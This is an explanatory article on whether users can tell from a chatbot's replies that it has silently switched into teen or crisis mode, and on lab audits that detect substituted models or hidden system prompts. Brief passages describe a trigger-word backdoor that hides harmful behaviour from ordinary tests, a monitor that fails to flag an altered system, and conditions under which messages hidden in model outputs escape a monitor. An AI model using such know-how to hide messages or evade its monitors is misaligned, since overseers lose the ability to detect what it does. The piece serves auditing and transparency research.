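# Whether users can detect a chatbot's silent switch into teen or crisis mode

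## What a silent mode switch is and what a user can see of it

Some companies change how their chatbots answer when software classifies a user as under 18 or in acute distress. The chatbot may then refuse to write a kind of story it wrote the day before, add a helpline number, or pass the message to a different model. Companies have not always told users at the time. But users can see changes in tone, refusals and offers of help, so they may notice the switch even if the company doesn't announce it. How much users can work out from the replies matters to adults misclassified as under 18, and to companies that hope an unannounced safeguard is harder to bypass.

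Suppose Dana, a 23-year-old trainee teacher, uses ChatGPT in the afternoons to prepare lessons for thirteen-year-olds and in the evenings to act out scenes for a romance novel. One Tuesday the replies get shorter. ChatGPT declines a love scene much like one it acted out on Monday, and when Dana pastes in a worksheet, it suggests working through the problems step by step. No message explains these changes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may have updated the model, Dana may have worded the request badly, or the software may have started to treat Dana as a minor.

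### Modes, triggers and notices

A mode is a set of instructions or filters, or a different model, that changes how a chatbot answers a given user or message. Teen mode applies when the company knows or predicts that an account's owner is under 18. Crisis mode applies when software classifies a message or conversation as showing acute distress or a risk of self-harm. The baseline is how the chatbot answers the same message without a switch.

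The trigger is whatever in the user's messages or account data causes the switch. A notice is a message, label or settings entry that shows the user which mode applies. A switch is silent if the user gets no notice when it happens, even if they could have found the mode on a settings page.

An account-level switch, as Dana's would be, applies to everything the account does until it is reversed. A message-level switch applies to a single message, and is usually called safety routing when another model writes the reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, after strong reactions from users, ChatGPT's head Nick Turley confirmed that tests had begun.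 He described the routing as temporary and decided message by message, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

### How ChatGPT arrives at an age

ChatGPT automatically applies teen mode to users who give an age from 13 to 17, and it estimates everyone else's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model whose inputs include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. Neither document gives the weight of each signal or the score that puts an account in teen mode.

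The age prediction places a user in one of two categories, under 18 or 18 and over, and many users can look up their category in their account settings. The category can change as new data comes in, and it can override the date of birth the user entered at sign-up. When there is too little information or the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 safeguards by default. Teen mode then restricts graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. ChatGPT also stops showing ads. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode can leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company, with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops running the prediction on that account.

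Published research shows more clearly than OpenAI's outline how a program might infer age from conversation alone. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chat services that have no account data, tested on 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues. The system decides whether a request justifies guessing at age at all, since a mention of school should not be enough, and whether the speaker is a minor. To decide whether the speaker is a minor, it has to tie each cue to the right person, because parents, teachers and adults remembering childhood also talk about school. Weak cues count only when several of them agree and no stronger cue contradicts them.

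Dana's lesson plans could mislead a cruder system. Zhang and colleagues chose the opposite default from OpenAI's. When the dialogue contains too little evidence, their program returns "not a minor", which they say does not establish that the user is an adult. Two services with the same thin evidence about Dana could therefore put her in different modes.

### What teen mode consists of

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, called it a separate version of the chatbot. That is misleading. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the same ChatGPT with extra tools and settings. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by a US non-profit that rates technology for families, is more exact: the product is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, and not a separate app or model. (A classifier is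 a program that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless.)

Some parts of teen mode affect the wording of replies. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the company's written rules for model behaviour. The principles call for extra care over self-harm, romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) went further and ruled out romantic language and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness. Other parts appear around the replies: reminders to take a break, a warning before some image uploads, and a prompt that steers homework requests towards Study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers.

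Teen mode is harder to detect because its parts also appear separately. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes one of them, a setting that makes replies more cautious about violence, roleplay and dieting. Teens cannot turn it off, but a linked parent may be able to, and adults can turn it on for themselves. Some workplaces and schools impose similar safeguards on their members. A cautious refusal is therefore weak evidence that the rest of teen mode is on. A change to the setting may also apply only to new conversations, so an existing chat can keep giving baseline replies after new chats have become more cautious.

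Not every company has a teen mode. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires users to be 18 or over. If a user says in conversation that they are younger, Anthropic's classifiers flag the account for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

### How a system detects distress, and what it may then change

Much of a chatbot's response to distress comes from its ordinary training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions, shift into supportive language, and point people who express suicidal intent to a helpline. Classifiers also block replies that break the rules, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users. Safety routing goes further and changes which model answers.

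Claude separates the layers more visibly. A classifier scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction, and shows a banner with sources of help. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* attributes the banner to a separate detection system, not to Claude. Once shown, the banner does not reappear for about two hours, so a user can infer little from its absence about whether the classifier has fired again.

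The evidence of distress can come from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations that a specially trained model writes in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. It may then refuse to give details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer in reply to a request that would look harmless by itself.

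All these detectors make mistakes, and because real crises are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A hypothetical detector that caught 45 of those 50 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to catch enough of them. The people who encounter crisis mode may therefore include many who are not in crisis, and they have good reason to find the change of tone odd.

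### Signs in the chat, and measures that leave none

A sign is anything a user can observe that is more common in one mode than in another. None of the signs in the table is conclusive, because each also has ordinary causes.

| Sign | How a switch may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Replies become shorter or longer | A model update; a simpler question |
| Tone | More sympathy or caution, less banter | The user's own change of tone |
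| Refusals | ChatGPT declines roleplay or graphic detail | Rules that apply to everyone; a setting the user chose |
| Helplines | A phone number in the reply, or a banner | Ordinary training; a story about suicide |
| Questions back | Safety questions appear or disappear | An ambiguous request |
| Delay | A reasoning model takes longer to answer | A hard question; a busy server |
| Labels and pop-ups | A model name, a break reminder, a Study mode prompt | A fault; a feature all users have |
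| Technical metadata | Exported data names a different model | Routing for reasons other than safety |

Users cannot always guess how a switch will change a chatbot's replies. OpenAI published a model reply to a frightened, delusional user that is long, offers calming exercises and a helpline, and ends with a question. But Common Sense Media compared teen accounts before and after the August 2026 launch and found that replies were about half as long afterward, and that the chatbot had largely stopped asking questions in response to crisis prompts. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing, so teen mode may not be the cause. Either way, Dana could not have known in advance whether to look for more questions or fewer.

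Delays and model names are unreliable signs of a switch into teen or crisis mode, because ChatGPT also changes models for reasons unrelated to safety. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* reported that ChatGPT's simplified menu can switch models automatically and that different prompts can trigger different models. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user said they had chosen one model but saw an older one named under every reply. The user's exported data also listed one model as the default and another as the model that answered. This is about the strongest evidence of a switch that someone outside OpenAI can get, but the user still had to ask whether the cause was a fault or an experiment.

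Other measures leave no sign in the conversation. If a parent has linked their account to a teen's, trained reviewers may look at a serious self-harm or eating-disorder concern and send the parent an alert. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists email, text message and push notification as the channels. The alert contains no transcript, and the teen's chat can continue unchanged. Adults who sign up for a similar feature get more warning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the person they nominated, and reviewers then decide whether to send the alert. OpenAI's description of the parental alert includes no such warning to the teen. Users also can't see when a safety summary is written, though it may lead to a later refusal.

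### Four things a user might infer

"Detecting the switch" can mean knowing that something changed, which mode applies, what triggered the change, or what the system has inferred about the user. Each takes more evidence than the one before.

Dana can tell that something changed just by having a sense of how the chatbot usually replies and noticing a difference too large to be chance. Chatbots vary their wording from one attempt to the next, so a week of curt replies is much stronger evidence of a change than a single one.

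Identifying the mode is harder because different modes can produce the same behavior. The refused love scene could be explained equally well by teen mode, the sensitive-content setting, or a new rule for all users. A notice can identify the mode immediately. OpenAI's settings page shows the age category, and the company now also sends an email and shows an in-app prompt when a new prediction moves an adult's account into teen mode.

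A user who knows which mode the chatbot is in may still not know what triggered it. If a single message triggered the switch, the user can resend that message with one change and compare the replies. Account-level prediction draws on weeks of activity, so the lesson plans, the after-school hours, a new account, or all of these together might have triggered Dana's switch, without any single message being decisive. With a safety summary, the trigger may be in an earlier conversation that the user has forgotten.

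The last element is the category or score the system has stored about the user, which the user can't reliably infer from the mode. Teen mode may be on because the system confidently estimated that Dana is 15, or because its estimate was so uncertain that it defaulted to teen mode. A crisis banner is also ambiguous, because Anthropic would rather show it to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. It means that the conversation touched on certain topics, not that anyone has judged the user suicidal.

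### Adaptation without a switch

Language models adjust to their input without any change of mode, so a reply that fits the user's age or mood doesn't prove that a mode is on. Assuming that it does is the most common mistake. A user who mentions being 13 will tend to get simpler examples from the same model, under the same instructions and filters. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) measured this in models that accept speech. It found that when the age was explicit, most models adapted easily to children and much less well to adults. When the voice was the only cue, no model adapted to both groups, and replies drifted towards the child's profile whoever was speaking. An adult who talks to such a model could get childish answers even though no software has classified the speaker as a child.

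Common Sense Media found the same gap in ChatGPT itself when testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age and adjusted its answers to it, but teen mode never came on. A parent reading those answers could easily have concluded that the protections were on.

A user can roughly tell adaptation from an account-level switch by whether it persists across chats. Adaptation depends on what the conversation contains, so it should fade in a new chat with no hint of age, whereas an account-level switch stays with the account. Saved memories make this test less reliable, because ChatGPT can use them to carry personal details from one chat to the next. The test hardly works for distress, because ordinary sympathy and safety routing both start with the upsetting message and may both be gone by the next one. A user who gets a single kind reply with a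 helpline number has little means of knowing whether the usual model or a substitute wrote it.

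## Why a switch that changes replies cannot be fully hidden

Suppose Dana sends ChatGPT the same request for a love scene many times, each time in a new chat. The replies vary because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so each possible reply has some probability. Let P be the probabilities without a switch and Q the probabilities in teen mode. Dana reads one reply and guesses whether it came from P or Q. Established statistical results about this kind of guess show that there is a limit to how well a company can hide a mode that changes what users read.

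The limit depends on the total variation distance between P and Q. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 27*, on statistical distances, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to the same event. An event is any group of replies, such as all refusals or all replies that contain a phone number. The distance runs from 0, when each reply is equally likely in both modes, to 1, when the modes have no replies in common.

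### Protection makes a mode detectable

Let H be the event that the reply is harmful. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap over all events, so the gap for H can't exceed it:

P(H) − Q(H) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The left side is the mode's protection on this prompt, measured as the fall in the rate of harmful replies. The right side determines how well anyone can guess the mode. If a fair coin decides which mode answers, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½(1 + TV), a result called Le Cam's lemma.

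Suppose a mode cuts harmful replies to a prompt from 30% to 2%. An observer can guess "no switch" after a harmful reply and "switch" after any other. That guess is right 30% of the time without the switch and 98% of the time with it, or 64% on average if the switch is equally likely to be on or off. An observer who knows how likely each reply is with and without the switch can do at least as well, and usually better, by also using length and tone. A single guess with 64% accuracy is weak evidence, but the company can't lower that figure without allowing more harmful replies.

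A company that cared most about concealment could reach this minimum by leaving harmless replies alone and replacing harmful ones with harmless replies that the chatbot might have written anyway. Real modes also add helplines and change the tone, which makes them easier to detect than the protection requires. Switching at random would make the minimal mode harder to detect, but would let more harmful replies through. If the mode acted on only half of the replies, the best guess would be right 57% of the time, but the rate of harmful replies would rise to 16%. The company could also make the safer behaviour standard for everyone. P and Q would then be the same and there would be no switch to detect, but adults would face the restrictions too.

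*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a simple teen mode across 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and a language model playing a teenager. In some conversations, the chatbot received a prompt that stated the user's age and told it to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. A language model then graded the conversations against 22 safety criteria that clinicians had helped write. The failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it.

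An observer who could grade as that model did would therefore guess the condition correctly about 59% of the time from a single criterion. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, so an observer using that criterion would be right about 70% of the time. But the chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time in both conditions. The prompt gave no protection there, so the bound doesn't guarantee that it left any sign. These rates are averages, and a particular chatbot's switch may be much easier or harder to detect.

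### How evidence adds up over several prompts

Suppose ChatGPT refuses Dana's romance prompts 20% of the time at baseline and 90% of the time in teen mode. A refusal is then 4.5 times as likely in teen mode as at baseline, so its likelihood ratio is 4.5. An answer has a likelihood ratio of 10/80, or one eighth, so it is evidence against teen mode. If the replies are independent, Dana can multiply their ratios. If the two modes were equally likely before she saw any replies, no other way of using the replies gives a more accurate guess.

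Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Natural logarithms measure the evidence in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A refusal adds 1.50 nats and an answer subtracts 2.08. In teen mode, where nine replies in ten are refusals, a prompt gives on average 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08, or about 1.15 nats. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it adds up over independent replies. Five prompts give about 5.7 nats on average, or odds of roughly 300 to 1 in favour of teen mode if both modes were equally likely at the start. If Dana initially thought there was a 1% chance that teen mode was on, that evidence would raise it to about 76%.

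No actual run of five prompts gives exactly the average, and the possible results are far apart:

| Refusals out of five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of teen mode, starting from 1% | How often in teen mode | How often at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,845 | 95% | 59% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 51 | 34% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.04 or less | 0.04% or less | 0.9% | 94% |

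The number of prompts Dana needs depends on how much the modes' replies differ. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on detecting tampering from a system's outputs. After N independent prompts, a test can flag the altered system more often than the original by at most N times the average total variation distance between their outputs. If two modes differ by one percentage point on average, an observer needs at least 50 prompts to guess correctly 75% of the time. Some finite number of prompts is enough if and only if the distance is above zero.

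The prompts also have to elicit replies that the mode changes. Su and colleagues planted a harmful instruction that acted only when a trigger word appeared. The altered model made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test prompt, but 81% of its replies to prompts with the trigger were harmful. Likewise, Dana could ask a thousand questions about train times without detecting a rule that affects only replies about romance.

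### Where real use departs from the calculation

Dana doesn't know that the baseline refusal rate is 20%. If it is 50%, five refusals in a row raise the probability of a switch from 1% to only 16%, not 95%. Learning the full distribution of a chatbot's replies is harder still. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) worked out how many queries a tester needs to estimate the distance between two language models. If the tester can read the models' probabilities, the number grows in proportion to the length of the reply. If the tester sees only sampled words, the paper's method needs a number of queries that grows with the square of the length, and the tester must be able to restart the model from any point in a reply, which chat users can't do. But users can detect a switch without measuring the whole distance, by finding one kind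 of reply whose rate has clearly changed.

The baseline for crisis mode is especially noisy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of them, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in response to 9.9%. If 56.4% were the baseline and crisis mode always discouraged self-harm or pointed to help, one such response would still be only 1.8 times as likely with crisis mode on as with it off.

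Refusals also vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small open model on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. For 32% of the prompts, the model's decision about whether to comply was not the same under every combination. If a chatbot answers a prompt one day and refuses it the next, the difference may therefore be due to chance rather than a switch.

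The figures in the table also assume that the replies are independent. Within one chat, an earlier refusal becomes part of the model's input and may lead it to refuse again. If the first refusal made the other four certain, all five would count as one, and Dana's 1% would rise to about 4%. Using separate chats helps, although saved memories can still link them.

Message-level routing also weakens the evidence, because the usual model may answer some of the test prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), an audit of services that resell access to AI models, treats this as a mixture of two models' replies. If only 30% of Dana's prompts reached the stricter model, the overall refusal rate would be 41%, and each prompt would give about a tenth as much evidence as before.

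The product may also change between tests. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that an improved model and extra safeguards had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. A user who compared chats from before and after could easily have mistaken this update for a switch into crisis mode, though it applied to everyone. Smaller shifts happen even when the model stays the same. Price and colleagues found that some server software gave slightly different probabilities when it processed a request alongside other people's. Dana could avoid much of this by having a friend send the same prompts at the same time from an account known to be in adult mode.

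Finally, testing can change how ChatGPT treats the account, so a user who sends a series of test messages may measure caution that those messages caused. An evening of messages about school could become part of the evidence OpenAI uses to predict the user's age, and messages about suicide could lead ChatGPT to write a safety summary. In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI found that its safety updates, which include these summaries, improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%.

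### Why most single suspicions are false alarms

If 10,000 adults in Dana's position each send one romance prompt, and 100 of them are in teen mode, ChatGPT refuses 90 of those 100 and 1,980 of the other 9,900. If all 2,070 people who get a refusal suspect a switch, only 90 of them, about 4%, are right. If just 10 of the 10,000 were in teen mode, fewer than 1 in 200 suspicions would be correct.

The starting probability a user should assign to crisis mode depends on what they have just written. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For a user picked at random, crisis mode is therefore an unlikely explanation for an unusually gentle reply. It is much more likely for someone who has just written about wanting to die, because crisis mode exists for such messages. To estimate the probability, a user would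 need to know what share of similar users the system has switched, and users rarely have that figure.

People who keep watching will also see suspicious clusters of refusals by chance. If a chatbot refuses 20% of such prompts without any switch, someone who sends five a day will get four or five refusals on about 0.67% of days. Over 100 days, that person has roughly an even chance of at least one such day. Among a million people doing the same, about 6,700 would have such a day on any given date, and they could share genuine screenshots as evidence of a switch that never happened.

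More suspicion doesn't make a switch easier to detect. Su and colleagues told the model GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of outputs from the untouched system and 52.6% of outputs from one with an altered prompt, so its flags gave almost no information about which system had been altered.

### Why the trigger is harder to find than the switch

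To notice a switch, Dana only has to compare two explanations, but finding what triggers it may mean choosing among hundreds. Suppose ten features of a message might matter, alone or together, such as a mention of homework or a spelling habit. That gives 1,024 combinations. Even if replies never varied by chance, each refusal or answer could rule out only half of the remaining combinations, so Dana would need ten prompts. With refusal rates of 20% and 90%, Dana would need at least about 25, even if every prompt were chosen perfectly. The Carnegie Mellon notes include a general version of this limit, Fano's inequality, which shows that every method of choosing among the candidates will often choose wrongly if they predict similar enough replies.

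A user could test for a switch by sending two messages that differ in one word, such as a word that suggests a school. A different reply would not by itself show a switch, because almost any edit can change a reply. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. They argue that no edit changes only the intended thing, because the new words also differ in other ways that affect the model.

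The proposed remedy is to compare each edit with a harmless rewording of about the same size. When this method was applied to an earlier medical study, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The method can still find real effects, since it detected a clear gender bias when models matched biographies to occupations. Dana would therefore need a third set of messages, in which the school word stays and an irrelevant word changes.

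Dana would also have to send each version many times. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the tester collects several replies to each version, measures how different the two groups are, and then repeatedly shuffles the replies between the groups to see how often chance produces a gap as large. With five replies to each version, Dana could detect only a very strong trigger. To reliably detect one that raised refusals from 20% to 35%, Dana would need roughly 140 replies to each. Even then, finding no difference wouldn't prove that the word has no effect, because the test detects only differences that its similarity measure captures.

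Long conversations are harder to compare fairly. Mock and colleagues could copy a conversation at a chosen point and continue each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager. Without the teen-aware prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a limit. So a user's manner can affect the replies more than half as much as the prompt affected the overall failure rate. A user who retypes a long chat will get different replies along the way, and the two versions may differ in dozens of places before the message being tested.

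Rewording messages may be useless when the trigger is based on account data, because Dana can't change how old the account is or when it was active last month. A proper minimal pair would require two accounts with the same history for weeks except for one habit, and the predicted age category might change only long after the habit did. Dana could therefore find out in an afternoon that teen mode is probably on but never learn why. Users may not need to know why, because people can adapt to a hidden rule by learning which messages get better answers, even if they can't state the rule.

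### What a company can still hide

A company can hide measures that don't affect the current replies, such as alerting a parent or writing a safety summary. The total variation distance between replies with and without the measure is then zero, so no amount of testing in that chat will reveal it. A summary can affect later replies, but OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without safety summaries. That suggests the summaries are hard to notice in ordinary chats but doesn't prove it, since people can like two replies equally and still tell them apart.

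Some changes to the replies themselves can also go unnoticed. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) models an observer as someone who sorts what they see into classes and can't tell apart two things in the same class. Mahran proved that a monitor can't detect messages hidden in a model's outputs if and only if the messages leave the frequency of every class unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a switch. If Dana notices only whether ChatGPT refuses, Dana can't detect a mode that rewrites every love scene but refuses just as often.

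The earlier bound therefore applies only to observers who can recognise the harm or something that changes with it. Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and a mode corrects the number. A user who notices only that the reply contains a dose will miss the correction, even though it may save their life. A pharmacist could spot it, and so could a user who saved both replies and compared the numbers.

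Users can show their chats to others, so a company that wants to keep a mode secret has to hide it from the sharpest person who might read them. Mahran also proved that an extra observer helps only if they can tell apart two things that everyone else confuses. A parent or a program that counts words might be able to do this. Because users can keep transcripts, a better observer may read the chat months later.

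The only way to keep every user from detecting teen mode in a chatbot's replies is for the chatbot to write exactly what it would have written at baseline. But then harmful replies are as common as before, and its replies protect nobody. A company can combine protection with some concealment only if the chatbot changes its replies to risky prompts and imitates the baseline on the rest. A user who never sends a risky prompt could then spend months in teen mode without any sign of it, while Dana would probably get a refusal at the first love scene.

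## Laboratory tests that identify a hidden model or instruction from text

When Dana suspects a switch, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the guess is right. Laboratory researchers make the switch themselves, so they can count how often a test catches it and how often the test raises a false alarm. Many of these experiments are about fraud by services that resell access to AI models. A dishonest reseller can advertise an expensive model and answer with a cheaper one. Like Dana, its customers have to work out from the text whether something behind the chatbot has changed.

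### Detecting a substitute model

In IRIS, the audit that Zhang and colleagues designed for such resellers, the auditor asks a service for short random strings, such as 16 coin tosses or eight digits. Language models are bad at producing these. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models assigned while writing strings of two symbols. For most pairs of symbols, one symbol was more than twice as likely as the other at over three quarters of the steps, so the string mostly followed a pattern that depended on the model, its settings and its instructions. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested, when set to reason as little as possible, began 41% of its digit strings with 274, compared with the 0.1% expected from a fair generator.

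IRIS treats the suspect service as a mixture of two models. If P is the distribution of replies from the advertised model, R the distribution from the substitute, and ε the share of requests that the substitute answers, the service's replies follow

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

When ε is 1, the substitute answers everything. When ε is 0.3, it answers 30% of requests, chosen at random.

The auditor first collects strings from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on features such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are. The classifier scores each new string by how untypical it is of the advertised model, and the auditor averages the scores over a batch.

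The auditor fixes the number of requests before contacting the suspect service. In a small pilot with batches of up to four strings, IRIS measures how often it ranks a genuine batch as more suspicious than one from a substitute. In theory, this error shrinks exponentially as batches grow, so the pilot shows roughly how many strings are needed to reach a target error rate. For example, if the error is 20% with one string and halves with each additional string, six strings bring it below 1%. IRIS uses a cautious estimate of the rate at which the error shrinks, because the pilot estimate tends to be slightly optimistic. Fixing the number in advance also stops an auditor from requesting more strings until a suspicious cluster turns up by chance.

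When the substitute answers only some requests, an average score can hide this, so IRIS counts the strings whose scores pass a threshold that genuine strings rarely pass. Suppose 5% of genuine strings and 65% of the substitute's pass it. If 23% of the suspect service's strings pass, the estimated share of requests answered by the substitute is (23 − 5)/(65 − 5), or 30%.

Zhang and colleagues report their accuracy partly as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen substitute batch as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On six sizes of the open model Qwen3, IRIS reached about 0.99 from a single string of 16 symbols. AUROC doesn't depend on the auditor's threshold for raising an alarm, so it doesn't give the number of false accusations.

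Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models, mixing the replies of one model with those of another and using 80 strings to test each mixture. They measured power, the share of real switches that a test flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of unchanged services that it wrongly flags. With 30% of requests diverted, mean power was 0.85 and the false-positive rate was 0.017. When IRIS had samples of the substitute model, it estimated the diverted share to within about four percentage points. Without samples, power fell only to 0.78, but IRIS could give only a minimum for the share.

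These figures cover the 218 of 272 pairs in which the substitute's strings passed the threshold clearly more often than genuine ones. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. Their exclusion matters for crisis mode because a company that routes sensitive messages to another of its own models may well choose a close relative. Across all 272 pairs, IRIS reliably caught a 30% diversion in about half. Power also fell quickly as the diverted share shrank, to 0.30 when the substitute answered 10% of requests and 0.11 when it answered 5%.

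Even at the headline figures, a flag does not prove that a service has been diverted. A diverted service is 50 times as likely to be flagged as an unchanged one, so a flag would raise the probability of diversion from 1% to about 34%. The false-positive rate may also be higher in other cases. It reached 56% for one of Zhang and colleagues' own pairs, and IRIS wrongly flagged four of the 16 unchanged services that Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested in *KBF*.

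Fang and colleagues' own test, KBF, uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. For example, if a model always gives the same wrong height for an obscure mountain, that answer helps to identify it, because other models may give the right height or a different wrong one. Questions about famous mountains wouldn't work, since most models answer them correctly, and questions about very obscure ones would get a different guess each time. KBF therefore has the genuine model propose numerical facts, keeps those it repeats consistently, and later counts how often the suspect service gives a different answer. In checks on four models, each repeated 84–93% of its own answers, while other models gave the same answers 44–79% of the time.

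Using 105 to 681 questions per model, KBF detected all 155 full substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model and flagged none of 16 unchanged services. Partial diversion was harder to detect. In simulations that replayed stored answers, KBF needed two rounds of questions. It reached 95% detection when a budget substitute handled 15–34% of requests, depending on the model pair, or when a substitute in the same class as the advertised model handled 22–55%.

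Counting tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, requires far fewer resources. Model families divide text differently, and developers who pay for access usually get a token count with each reply. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) simulated a silent swap by replacing GLM-5.3 with GPT-4o mini under the same service label. Before the swap, the counts matched a GLM-5.3 reference on all five test prompts. Afterwards, the differences ranged from −7 to 23 tokens.

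Xi's experiment used five prompts and one live pair of models, plus a replay of stored data for a second pair. It shows that the method can work but gives no useful estimate of how often it fails. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 divide text in the same way, so a swap between them would have left the token counts unchanged. The method also doesn't analyze the text of the replies, and people chatting in an app don't normally see token counts.

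### Detecting new instructions for the same model

Teen mode in ChatGPT is a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers, so the same model may keep answering under different instructions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of change, in which the configuration drifts while the model name stays the same, from model substitution, which most published tests look for. A test that is excellent at catching substitution can therefore be useless for detecting teen mode.

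KBF raised no false alarms in 25 trials in which Fang and colleagues gave unchanged models roles such as customer support or medical triage. This is useful for catching resellers, who may have honest reasons to add instructions. But KBF would probably also miss a teen mode that consisted only of instructions, because telling a model to avoid romance doesn't change the facts it recalls.

IRIS raised six alarms in the same trials, all when the model had been given a role. Fang and colleagues count them as errors, but someone looking for new instructions would count them as successes. But the roles may not have caused the alarms, since each of those trials also changed the temperature or added documents to the prompt.

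Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS to detect configuration changes. They made 237 configurations from 25 open models by varying the temperature, model compression and system prompt (the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's messages). One system prompt was meant to make the model safer, another made it more harmful, and two gave it political personas. FLIPS prompted each configuration to produce random strings made of two symbols, which could be words such as "car" and "sun". From 32 strings, it identified the right configuration 77% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for random guessing.

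These requests had nothing to do with safety or politics. The system prompt still changed the replies detectably because the model processes it before each one. This is the best evidence that harmless questions could reveal an account-level mode. But system prompts were among the hardest differences to detect. FLIPS identified the harmful prompt 86% of the time and the political personas only 55–57%.

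FLIPS also needs samples of each configuration in advance. When Richardeau and colleagues left a tenth of the configurations out of its library, it flagged strings from those configurations as unfamiliar 41% of the time. But it also flagged many strings from configurations that were in the library, so only 23% of its flags were correct. Dana has no labelled samples of teen mode. Someone with an account registered to a teenager could collect them, though they would go out of date whenever OpenAI changed the model or its instructions.

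White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, used ordinary conversation, which is closer to Dana's situation. They had one language model chat with others about subjects such as customer support and negotiation, and collected 240,000 conversations with six models under 40 system prompts. A classifier that looked at word choice and style identified the model from a few turns with 98% accuracy. It distinguished even between the two sizes of the open model gpt-oss with 95% accuracy.

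White and colleagues then trained a program to tell whether two conversations came from the same model and system prompt. The training conversations used 15 system prompts, and the test conversations used five others. Each test compared conversations from the same model on the same topic, so only the system prompt could differ. The program's AUROC, the measure also used for IRIS, was 0.768 when it compared one conversation with another, 0.83 for five with five, and 0.943 for 50 with 50.

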